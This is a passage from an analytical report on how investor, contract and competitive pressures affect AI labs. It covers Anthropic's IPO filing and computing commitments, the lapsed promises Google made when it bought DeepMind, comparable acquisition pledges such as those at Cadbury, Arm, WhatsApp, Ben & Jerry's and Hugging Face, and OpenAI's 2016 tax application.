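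Anthropic's own total is the best one to use, and by 10 November it had risen to $900.9 billion, according to Observer. It is higher than the sum of the contracts listed by Tom's Hardware, which notes that the filing mentions other deals without describing them.

Commentators often convert these totals into years of revenue, and the result depends heavily on which revenue figure they use. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $32.6 billion a year, and at that rate $417 billion is nearly 13 years of revenue. At the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz gave for the third quarter, it is about six years, and using the $17 billion in the amended filing barely changes that. The $900.9 billion total is about 13 years of revenue even at the third quarter's pace.

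The contracts run as far as 2045, so the payments due soon matter more. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and its annualized third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion. If sales stopped growing, Anthropic would have to draw on its reserves to pay for computing alone.

### What the warnings are worth

Anthropic warned investors that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. *Racing to the Precipice* starts from almost the same assumption. In the draft that Wang and Soni read, Anthropic also said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, that new models drive its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz found a stronger claim in the public version, where Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals if it didn't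 achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.

These passages are weak evidence that competition has changed anything at Anthropic. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so they have good reason to list whatever could go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Even so, Anthropic's list is unusually long. It runs 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. But a warning that caution could make the company lose its lead doesn't show whether anyone has ever set caution aside to keep that lead.

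The prospectus may also understate how far Anthropic would go for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

Anthropic's warnings to investors also include commercial reasons for the company to be careful. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports its warning that mishandling safety could damage its brand and finances. According to Mint, it also warned that the harm from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. The simplest race models leave out this effect of liability. Walter told Observer that customers will pay for AI they can trust, but that Anthropic "cannot afford to fall too far behind".

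The figures deserve more trust than the warnings because American law makes a company liable for false statements in a registration statement. But the regulator doesn't vouch for the figures, and the cover of Anthropic's S-1 includes the standard notice saying so.

### How the pressure reaches a lab

Investors in OpenAI's 2024 funding round wrote their demands into the contract. OpenAI's directors could reject the restructuring those investors wanted, but the company would then have owed the investors $6.6 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, also made funding conditional on the restructuring. Such terms are the most direct form of pressure in the financial record because they tie money to one particular decision.

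Amazon agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion of financing in $5 billion installments, each of which depends on Anthropic reaching a specified amount of computing capacity, according to Mint's *Explained*. If Anthropic slowed its expansion for safety reasons, it would have to wait longer for the money, even though Amazon didn't ask it to change its mission or safety policy.

Anthropic can't cut its computing bills as easily as its customers can cut their spending. Usage-based sales brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer, and customers can reduce their use at any time. But about 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft either couldn't be canceled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it has to pay Google the difference, and the Amazon contract has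 similar terms. Anthropic warned that slower growth could therefore strain its cash and make it more likely to default on its financing, according to NDTV Profit.

These fixed bills are a problem for Anthropic only if it loses revenue. It uses the same computing capacity for research and for customers, and Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that customers want more than it can supply. If Anthropic stopped training a model, it could sell some of the freed capacity. The bills are therefore a stronger argument against withdrawing a popular model than against pausing research, at least while customers still want the existing models.

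It is uncertain how long customers would want a lab's existing models, because AI products become outdated quickly. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download for free trail the best paid ones by only about four months, so a lab that stops releasing new models soon has to compete with much cheaper ones.

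A rival's release can also change a lab's plans within weeks. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. All of the paused projects in that account were commercial, so the episode is evidence that OpenAI reacts strongly to rivals, but not that safety work suffered.

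There is less evidence about staff who are paid in equity. Someone whose savings are in a lab's shares loses money if a delay lowers the price, and may leave for a rival if the price stays low. The best available figure is indirect. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $1.3 billion for the nine months, but an adjusted operating profit of $4.1 billion, which excludes share-based pay and some other costs. Share-based pay therefore makes up part of the $5.4 billion difference. That is enough to give many employees a personal interest in growth, but it doesn't show that they act on it. A lab can also lose people by moving too fast, as it did when safety researchers resigned in 2024.

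Anthropic's most complicated relationships are with companies that are at once its investors, suppliers and rivals. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, will receive at least $110 billion from it for computing, and develops its own AI models. According to Mint, Anthropic made 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic told investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Two customers also account for about a fifth of its revenue. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* says they are widely believed to be Microsoft and SpaceX, which are both also suppliers.

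Amazon has no votes, no board seat and a stake capped at 12%, so it can't order Anthropic to release a model. It would have to apply any pressure through prices, access to chips or how prominently it offers Claude to its cloud customers, and doing so would risk its own investment. Companies that sell Anthropic computing earn more when it uses more, so they would probably prefer it to grow quickly, though this is inferred from their interests rather than from anything they are recorded as asking for.

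### What a three-month delay would cost

Suppose Anthropic holds back every new model for three months to do more testing, while its rivals keep releasing theirs. The following rough estimate of the cost is not from the filing. It assumes that Anthropic would otherwise take in $17 billion that quarter, 80% of it from models under six months old.

A three-month delay would put about $3.4 billion of Anthropic's $17 billion in quarterly revenue at risk, if sales are spread evenly over a model's first six months. This is the revenue it would have earned from models released during the delay. On that assumption, those models would have supplied none of the revenue on the first day of the quarter and 40% on the last, or 20% on average. Counting all revenue from models less than six months old, which is 80% of the total or $13.6 billion, would greatly overstate the amount at risk, because Anthropic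 would already be selling most of those models when the delay began.

Anthropic wouldn't lose all of that, because many customers would keep using an existing Claude model until the new one arrived. If customers accounting for half of the revenue did so, the loss would be $1.7 billion. But new models may drive sales growth. Revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter. If it would otherwise have risen by 47% again, and the delay stopped all growth, Anthropic would take in $8 billion less.

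The cost could be higher if customers left permanently for a rival, or lower if Anthropic sold the computing time it saved on training. Delaying only one model would also cost less. But even $8 billion is only about 6% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September.

### Room to refuse

Anthropic's reserves have grown a great deal since September. It was due to receive about $79.4 billion from its stock market listing, according to Hindustan Times, and business partners including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were to buy another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Added to the September reserves, this comes to about $237 billion, before fees and any spending since then.

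In its 2 November filing, Anthropic expected $447.5 billion of its commitments to fall due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the first year. If it pays the rest in equal monthly amounts, $237 billion would cover these commitments until early 2029 with no revenue. This is an extreme case and ignores salaries and all other costs, but it makes it hard to argue that Anthropic must release a model on schedule to survive.

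Amodei made a similar argument on the day of the listing, saying that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Investors seem to have accepted that they would have little say. They ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available despite the founders' voting majority, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

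However, the founders have a lot of money at stake. According to Mint, each of the seven holds more than 200 million shares, worth at least $16.6 billion at the offering price. If a delay made the shares fall by 10%, each founder would lose at least $1.7 billion on paper. Shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they don't need to if the founders want the same thing. Founders who would still have $15 billion might not care much about the loss, though.

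A delay would probably hurt Anthropic most through its share price. Its market value reached about $2 trillion on the first day of trading, so a 1% fall would erase about $20 billion, more than twice the highest plausible estimate above for lost revenue. Anthropic wouldn't lose any cash from such a fall, but its shares would be worth less when it next wanted to sell them or use them to pay staff, and Mowshowitz expects it to need even more computing than it has already ordered.

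OpenAI probably has less room than Anthropic to refuse investors' conditions. Mint reported that OpenAI's losses deepened while Anthropic was making its first operating profit, and forecasts reported in December 2025 put OpenAI's 2028 loss at $74 billion. A lab losing that much has to keep raising money, and each round gives investors another chance to set conditions, as they did in 2024.

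## What became of promises made at acquisitions

Anthropic's founders can refuse their investors because they kept a majority of the votes when they took the company public. Founders who sell a whole company give up that power and depend on the buyer's promises. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, has spent longer under an owner than any other frontier lab. Its sale contract is secret, so sales with better-known terms are useful comparisons: those of WhatsApp, Ben & Jerry's, Cadbury and the chip designer Arm.

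### What Google promised DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. On 26 January 2014 The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had beaten Facebook to the company. Google was paying more than $500 million and had agreed to set up an ethics board to ensure that nobody abused the technology.

In The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published in January 2017, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, recalled that Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms". He said DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee its work, but added that he hadn't been privy to the details of the negotiations. If he is right, the sellers accepted less money up front in exchange for a promise that Google had to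 keep over many years.

Google certainly promised a board, as DeepMind's leaders later confirmed in public, but the board's intended powers are much less clear. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (1843 magazine, 2019) reported that the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Tallinn remembered a board that would "oversee and consult". Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, said in a comment carried by Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* that an ethics board should merely raise issues that software designers might not consider. People used the term "ethics board" both for a body that could stop Google from using its most valuable technology and for one that could only raise issues.

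The reported limits on military use are also second-hand. Cade Metz, in *Genius Makers* (2021), and Billy Perrigo, in TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* (2024), both reported that DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that Google would not use the technology for military purposes. Perrigo reported that the promise also covered surveillance. Both accounts appeared many years after the sale, and without the contract, readers cannot tell whether the limit covered only DeepMind's own work or also anything Google later built on it.

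### The ethics board and the health panel

In late 2014 Hassabis was setting up the ethics board inside Google, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, which drew on an MIT Technology Review profile. In January 2016 he told The Guardian that the board had convened and was "progressing very well". He described it as internal and confidential, and said its main purpose so far was to educate its members. DeepMind refused to name the members or disclose what they discussed.

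According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and never met again. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman were among those who attended. That December, Musk co-founded OpenAI, and Hoffman was one of its first backers. Olson reports that Google gave conflicts of interest as one reason for ending the board. Such conflicts justified replacing Musk and Hoffman, but they don't explain why Google didn't appoint other people. Olson's account is compatible with what Hassabis said in 2016, since he never claimed that the board had met more than once.

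A DeepMind spokesperson told The Guardian that the company wanted independent experts from outside AI, who needed a long time to learn the field. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, said that setting up the board well probably mattered more than setting it up quickly, because it would deal with long-term issues. Both were reasonable defences of the delay in 2017, but they became weaker each year that no board appeared.

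DeepMind created a second board for its work with British hospitals, and this one was public. Its members included the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and it first met in June 2016. Suleyman promised that DeepMind would not pay the members or put them under contract, and that they could speak publicly about what they found. He also promised that DeepMind would not link patients' data to Google accounts or products.

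In November 2018 DeepMind announced that its health team was moving to Google, and the panel closed. Google told critics that hospitals would still control their data. The panel had done what Suleyman said it would and published critical reports, but it belonged to a unit that Google could reorganise whenever it liked, and its members had no power to object.

### The talks about independence

Google reorganised in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, and some of its businesses became separate companies alongside it. DeepMind's founders hoped DeepMind would become one of these, and then asked for more independence. Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023) describes a plan for a "global interest company" with both independent trustees and ordinary directors. Olson reports that the founders also considered a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that many charities use, which has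 members instead of shareholders.

Each of these forms would have required Google to give up more control than the one before. As a separate Alphabet company, DeepMind would still have answered to Alphabet as its shareholder. Independent trustees could have overruled Alphabet on some questions. If DeepMind had become a company limited by guarantee, Alphabet would have held no shares in it.

DeepMind's talks with Google about autonomy ended in April 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported this a month later, citing people familiar with the matter, in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). The founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, and in 2014 they had wanted a board that could check Google. On a video call, Hassabis told staff that the effort to gain autonomy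 was over and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

Google had strong, ordinary reasons to refuse DeepMind independence. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, according to its British accounts, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, about £44 million, but its income came from other Alphabet companies. Google would therefore have had to keep funding a company it no longer controlled, which Alphabet's directors would have had trouble justifying to shareholders. Google had also had a bad experience with an external council on AI ethics, which it announced in 2019 and dissolved within about ten days, after staff objected to one of the members.

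DeepMind's founders had little leverage because they had already sold their shares. They could only threaten to resign, which would have meant losing access to Google's computing power. Resigning may have been especially unattractive to Hassabis. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes him as wanting both to understand reality as a scientist and to play a pivotal part in the arrival of new intelligences. Both would be hard to do outside a company with enormous computing power.

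Mallaby's history rests partly on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. It is therefore good evidence of what Hassabis wanted and how he now explains his choices, but weaker evidence of what Google agreed to in 2014, because he was a party to that negotiation and was recalling it about a decade later.

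As far as anyone has shown, Google never committed to making DeepMind independent, so the failed talks did not break a promise. Its promise of an ethics board did lapse.

### Whether rivalry explains it

If rivalry were the main reason DeepMind's founders lost their safeguards, most of the losses should have come after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google's management feared for its search business. Losses caused mainly by Google's ordinary control as owner should instead have started soon after the sale and continued steadily.

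| Date | Step | Evidence | Competition at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind and promises an ethics board | Press reports, later confirmed by DeepMind; contract secret | Facebook also wants DeepMind |
| 2015 | The board meets, apparently only once | Olson's sources; a public remark by Hassabis | OpenAI starts in December |
| November 2018 | DeepMind's health team moves to Google; its panel closes | Public announcement | No obvious AI rival involved |
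| April 2021 | Google ends the talks on independence | Unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal | OpenAI's GPT-3 is ten months old; ChatGPT is 19 months away |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain | Public announcement | ChatGPT is less than five months old |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Published texts | Rivals began taking military work in 2024 |

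DeepMind had lost its outside oversight before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI's founding may have helped end the ethics board, but by creating a conflict of interest rather than a fear of falling behind. The closing of the health panel looks like routine corporate reorganization. It is less clear whether competition drove Google's refusal in 2021. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI two years earlier, and GPT-3 had shown that language models could become a business, so Google may already have seen DeepMind as too valuable to let go. But Google owned and funded DeepMind, so it would have had nearly the same reasons to refuse without any rival.

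Commercial integration also started early. A headline at Stanford CIS described DeepMind as a startup that would work directly with Google's search team.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, after for nine years letting the two work separately and sometimes compete. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that one team backed by Google's computing power would speed up progress. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, Hassabis used a method from his years in video games, forming "strike teams" and moving researchers onto shared code with defined goals. Within two and a half years, Google's Gemini models outranked OpenAI's on benchmarks. The release of Gemini 3 led Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI.

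The main thing DeepMind lost to competition was its researchers' freedom to choose their own problems, which Google had never publicly promised to protect forever. The merger also gave Hassabis more power by putting him in charge of nearly all of Google's advanced AI research. Someone who trusts him could argue that this protects the public better than an ethics board would have, but that protection depends on Google continuing to employ him and on his views staying the same.

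The sale also sheltered DeepMind from the investor pressure that OpenAI faces. TBPN Digest reports Mallaby's view that OpenAI, which doesn't expect to break even until 2030, is at a structural disadvantage against a lab inside Alphabet. DeepMind has never had to accept an investor's conditions to pay for its next model, though it is exposed to pressure from its one owner.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

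In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June that year Pichai published AI principles that listed uses Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies that violated international law and human rights. He added that Google would continue to work with the military in other areas.

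Google made this commitment unilaterally, no one outside the company could enforce it, and Google could amend it. There is some evidence that Google gave up potential revenue to keep it. In October 2018, the company withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. However, it also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract, so it might have lost anyway.

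On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles that replaced the list with calls for human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the change in a joint post. They wrote that the world was competing for AI leadership at a difficult geopolitical time, and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

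Google rewrote this commitment, by the definitions used for the others, because it announced the change and replaced the text before anyone had shown that it was breaking the old version. Some employees had already objected to its military work. Perrigo reported in 2024 that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind had signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations.

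Google changed its principles after its main American competitors had moved towards military work, which fits well with rivalry as an explanation. OpenAI had removed a ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic announced a partnership with the defence contractor Palantir. But Google's change also came two weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and its cloud business had wanted more government work for years, regardless of what other AI labs did.

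Immediate revenue is an unlikely motive. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so even the full $200 million would be less than 0.1% of a year's sales. If there was a financial motive, it was probably the prospect of much larger contracts later, or the value of good relations with the government.

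Hassabis's part in the change suggests that a promise made at an acquisition can be dropped even when the original founder stays in charge. He had reportedly asked for the ban on military use in 2014, he was still in charge of the lab in 2025, and he co-signed the case for dropping Google's ban. He may have had good reasons for reconsidering, since the war in Ukraine and China's progress in AI had changed many people's views on defence work.

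### Four sales with longer records

In September 2009 the American food company Kraft bid for the British chocolate maker Cadbury, which was planning to close its Somerdale factory near Bristol and move production to Poland. Kraft said it believed it could keep the factory open. It took control of Cadbury on 2 February 2010 and announced a week later that Somerdale would close, with the loss of about 400 jobs. Kraft said the move to Poland was further along than it had realised.

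The Takeover Panel, which regulates bids for British public companies, publicly criticised Kraft. It concluded that Kraft had lacked a reasonable basis for its statement, even if Kraft had believed it. The Panel could not reopen the factory, but in 2011 it changed its rules so that a bidder who states its plans for jobs and sites must normally stick to them for a year. Since a further reform in 2015, bidders have had to choose between two kinds of statement. A statement of intention must be honest and reasonable when the bidder makes it. A "post-offer undertaking" is binding for a stated period, and the Panel can ask a court to enforce it.

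SoftBank made the first prominent use of the new undertakings when it bought Arm in 2016 for about £24 billion. It promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and to at least double its British staff within five years. These promises were unusually easy to enforce, because anyone with the payroll could count employees and an outside body had the legal power to act. SoftBank reported that it had met the staffing target by the September 2021 deadline.

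It is less clear whether keeping the promise cost SoftBank anything. SoftBank had said it wanted Arm to grow, so it might have hired many of the same people anyway. In March 2022, six months after the undertakings ran out, Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States. This suggests that SoftBank had kept more people than it wanted to, but Arm had other reasons to save money by then. Nvidia's plan to buy Arm had just collapsed, and SoftBank was preparing to sell Arm shares on the stock market instead.

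When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014, WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum promised users that it would stay independent and that no advertisements would interrupt their conversations. A month later, he wrote that he wouldn't have agreed to the deal if WhatsApp had been forced to change its values. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned both companies that they still had to honour WhatsApp's existing privacy promises.

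In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its terms so that it could share users' phone numbers with Facebook, including for advertising. Existing users had a limited time to opt out of the advertising use. Because WhatsApp announced the new terms, the change counts as a rewritten promise.

In May 2017, the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it false information during the 2014 review of the WhatsApp merger, not for breaking its word to users. Facebook had said it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission found that this was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. Facebook said the errors were unintentional. The fine was well under 1% of the purchase price, and the Commission left the merger in place because its approval had not depended on the false information.

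The Commission can go further when a buyer gives it misleading information. In October 2026 it charged a private equity firm with doing so over a €19 billion purchase of an Italian telephone network, and The National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) notes that such cases can end with the loss of merger clearance as well as a fine. But a buyer that sincerely promises something and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily misled the regulator, so this power may not apply.

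WhatsApp's founders had also written a penalty into their contracts. Brian Acton told Forbes in 2018 that they could collect all their remaining shares early if Facebook introduced ways of making money from WhatsApp without their consent. This clause was a hostage in Williamson's sense. When Acton tried to use it, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring such plans and had not introduced them. He did not contest this, and when he left in 2017 he gave up about $850 million. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, put advertisements into WhatsApp in 2025, in a tab separate from people's conversations. Meta could claim that this kept the letter of Koum's promise, which was about interruptions.

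Acton's clause failed partly because it would have paid the founders rather than the users. Once a founder decides the money isn't worth a lawsuit, nobody is left to enforce the clause. Tallinn and DeepMind's founders were in much the same position.

Unilever's purchase of Ben & Jerry's in 2000, for $326 million, came closest to solving this problem. The merger agreement set up an independent board with primary responsibility for the ice cream maker's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled the finances and daily operations. The board could sue, and it could outlast the founders because its members chose most of their successors and it had no end date.

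The arrangement survived for two decades with only occasional disputes. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever at first said it respected the board's right to decide. Several American states then sold their Unilever investments, and in June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who kept selling in the settlements.

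The board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale that August because the board had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December. The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by stopping it from speaking publicly about Gaza. It later also alleged that Unilever had removed the company's chief executive over his support for its activism. Unilever denied wrongdoing.

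Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum then announced a nine-year limit on board members' terms, which made the board's chair ineligible to continue. Term limits are common and can be good practice, but this one also allowed Magnum to remove the person who had led two lawsuits against Unilever.

Ben & Jerry's is one of the three businesses in which Fried and Reiter found guardians who could override investors. Its board did act as an enforcer, and Unilever had to spend time and money defending itself. But the board depended on Unilever for information, and a court would not block the sale of the Israeli business while the case was pending, so the business had a new owner before a judge could decide who was right.

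| Sale | Promise | Enforcer | Term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's to Unilever, 2000 | An independent board protects the social mission | The board, in court | No end date | Held for about 20 years; disputed since 2022 |
| Cadbury to Kraft, 2010 | Kraft believes it can keep Somerdale open | The Takeover Panel, by public criticism only | None stated | Broken |
| DeepMind to Google, 2014 | An ethics and safety board | At most the sellers | Secret | Lapsed |
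| DeepMind to Google, 2014 | Reported ban on military use | At most the sellers | Secret | Unclear; Google rewrote its own similar pledge in 2025 |
| WhatsApp to Facebook, 2014 | Privacy, and no advertisements interrupting conversations | The founders, through their shares; regulators in cases of deception | None stated | Privacy terms rewritten in 2016 |
| Arm to SoftBank, 2016 | Headquarters in Cambridge; British staff at least doubled | The Takeover Panel, through the courts | Five years | Kept, at an uncertain cost |

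SoftBank's promise has the best record in the table and was also the easiest to write down, because a company can commit to employing a certain number of people by a certain date. "Safe" development of a technology that doesn't exist yet is much harder to define, so a lab's founders couldn't simply have copied SoftBank's undertakings. But they could have asked for things they could count, such as a minimum number of board meetings a year, a published list of members, or a fixed share of computing power for safety research.

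### Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and hosts over 3 million models. Nvidia is paying $11.9 billion for the company and about $1 billion more in shares to keep its staff, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*.

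Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised in the company's announcement that "Hugging Face will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face". He also promised continued support for open models from every developer and for rival chips and cloud services. He did not say who would enforce these promises, how long they would last or what the penalty would be for breaking them.

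Part of this promise should be easy for Nvidia to keep. It sells chips to people who run open models, so it gains when there are more such models, and it says it already contributes more open models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else. Supporting rival chips may be harder, because Nvidia could lose sales if Hugging Face makes it easy to move a model from Nvidia's chips to those of AMD or Google.

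The wording leaves room for favouritism. Commentators cited in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia could make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. That would not *require* anyone to use its chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) also says the question to watch is whether Nvidia steers developers toward its products. Outsiders would find such steering hard to prove, because Nvidia's engineers might simply do better work on the chips they know best.

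Hugging Face had its own reasons to sell. Huang wrote that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had approached him, and an analyst at S&P Global told Axios that the company probably needed "deeper pockets" to grow. DeepMind's founders also gained an owner that could fund their work.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people cited in *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The department often asks such questions about large mergers, and they may not lead to action.

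Huang left before the promise could take effect. He resigned as chief executive and director on 12 November, according to Martin's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (2026). Delangue said his company would keep fighting for open-source AI, but according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026), Hugging Face gave no details of its talks with Kress, the interim leader. Nvidia still listed the agreement among its achievements when it published its quarterly results later that month, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026). The promise came from the company, so it didn't end when Huang left. But his successor may care less about open models than he did, and nobody can make her keep the site as he described it.

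Regulators could make Nvidia's promise enforceable by approving the purchase only on condition that it treats rival chips equally. They had a similar choice when Nvidia tried to buy Arm in 2020. Arm licenses its designs to many of Nvidia's competitors, and Nvidia promised to keep those licences open to all. British, European and American authorities investigated. The FTC told Nvidia its concerns and the two looked for solutions, according to Next INpact's *Rachat d’ARM par NVIDIA*. They didn't find one that satisfied the FTC, which sued to block the deal in December 2021. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later, so nobody learned whether it would have kept its promise.

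Nvidia made another such promise in December 2025, when it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. It pledged to continue open access and support. The Justice Department has examined that purchase too, according to NDTV. That deal has closed, so SchedMD's users will probably find out before Hugging Face's users how Nvidia treats a neutral tool it owns.

Business partners can also protect themselves by leaving. The Indian Express reported that after SpaceX bought the company behind the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced it would withdraw its models from Cursor because it couldn't be sure SpaceX would respect their contract. Chip designers who distrust Nvidia could likewise rely less on Hugging Face. The risk of losing them gives Nvidia a commercial reason to keep its promise, as long as a good alternative site exists. The public had no similar way to withdraw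 from DeepMind when its ethics board stopped meeting.

### How often buyers keep their promises

These sales are famous mostly because something went wrong or because the promise was unusual. A buyer that keeps a factory open for ten years as promised doesn't make the news. Some broken promises also stay hidden, and the public learned of DeepMind's ethics board only because someone leaked it. Missing the kept promises makes buyers look worse than they are, while missing the hidden breaches makes them look better, and it isn't known which effect is larger.

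The sample is also very small. The five completed sales in the table weren't chosen at random, and SoftBank appears to have done what it promised. Even if the sales had been chosen at random and the buyer had failed in all five, the true failure rate could be as low as 55%, since at that rate five failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

Systematic research covers related questions. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), by Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, examined more than 100 sales of American public companies to private equity firms and found that the companies' leaders negotiated gains for shareholders and for themselves but generally little protection for employees or other groups. If that is typical, the usual problem is that sellers never ask for such promises, and DeepMind's founders were exceptional in asking.

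*The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012* (2017) examined the results of 89 orders that let companies merge if they accepted conditions. When a company had to sell a complete ongoing business to a competitor, the remedy succeeded every time. When it had to sell only selected assets, the remedy succeeded about 70% of the time. These rates are high, but the government enforced the conditions, and most required a single sale that the FTC could easily verify. A promise to develop AI safely or to keep a platform neutral requires a company to act as promised for many years.

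Britain's takeover rules could produce better figures. Bidders who state their intentions for jobs and sites must now report after a year on whether they followed them. A researcher could collect every such statement at the time of the bid and compare it with the later report, counting kept promises as well as broken ones. The sample would include few AI labs, since most are private American companies, and a one-year report would have come before almost everything that happened to DeepMind after its acquisition.

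## OpenAI's charter clauses compared over time

Google's contract with DeepMind is secret, so outsiders can't check what Google agreed to in 2014. OpenAI made most of its promises in public documents, and anyone can compare the old and new versions. The comparison shows roughly when each promise changed and in which direction, but not why OpenAI changed it or what the company was doing in the meantime.

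### The 2016 tax application

An American nonprofit seeking tax exemption as a charity must describe its plans to the Internal Revenue Service. OpenAI applied on 1 September 2016 and received its exemption two months later (OpenAI, 2017). It wrote that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI also said that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies, that it intended to make its research freely available to the public, and that regular sharing was central to its mission.

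Most of this describes intentions, which are weaker than commitments. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that a charity may change its plans as long as it reports the changes on its annual returns, which OpenAI had done.

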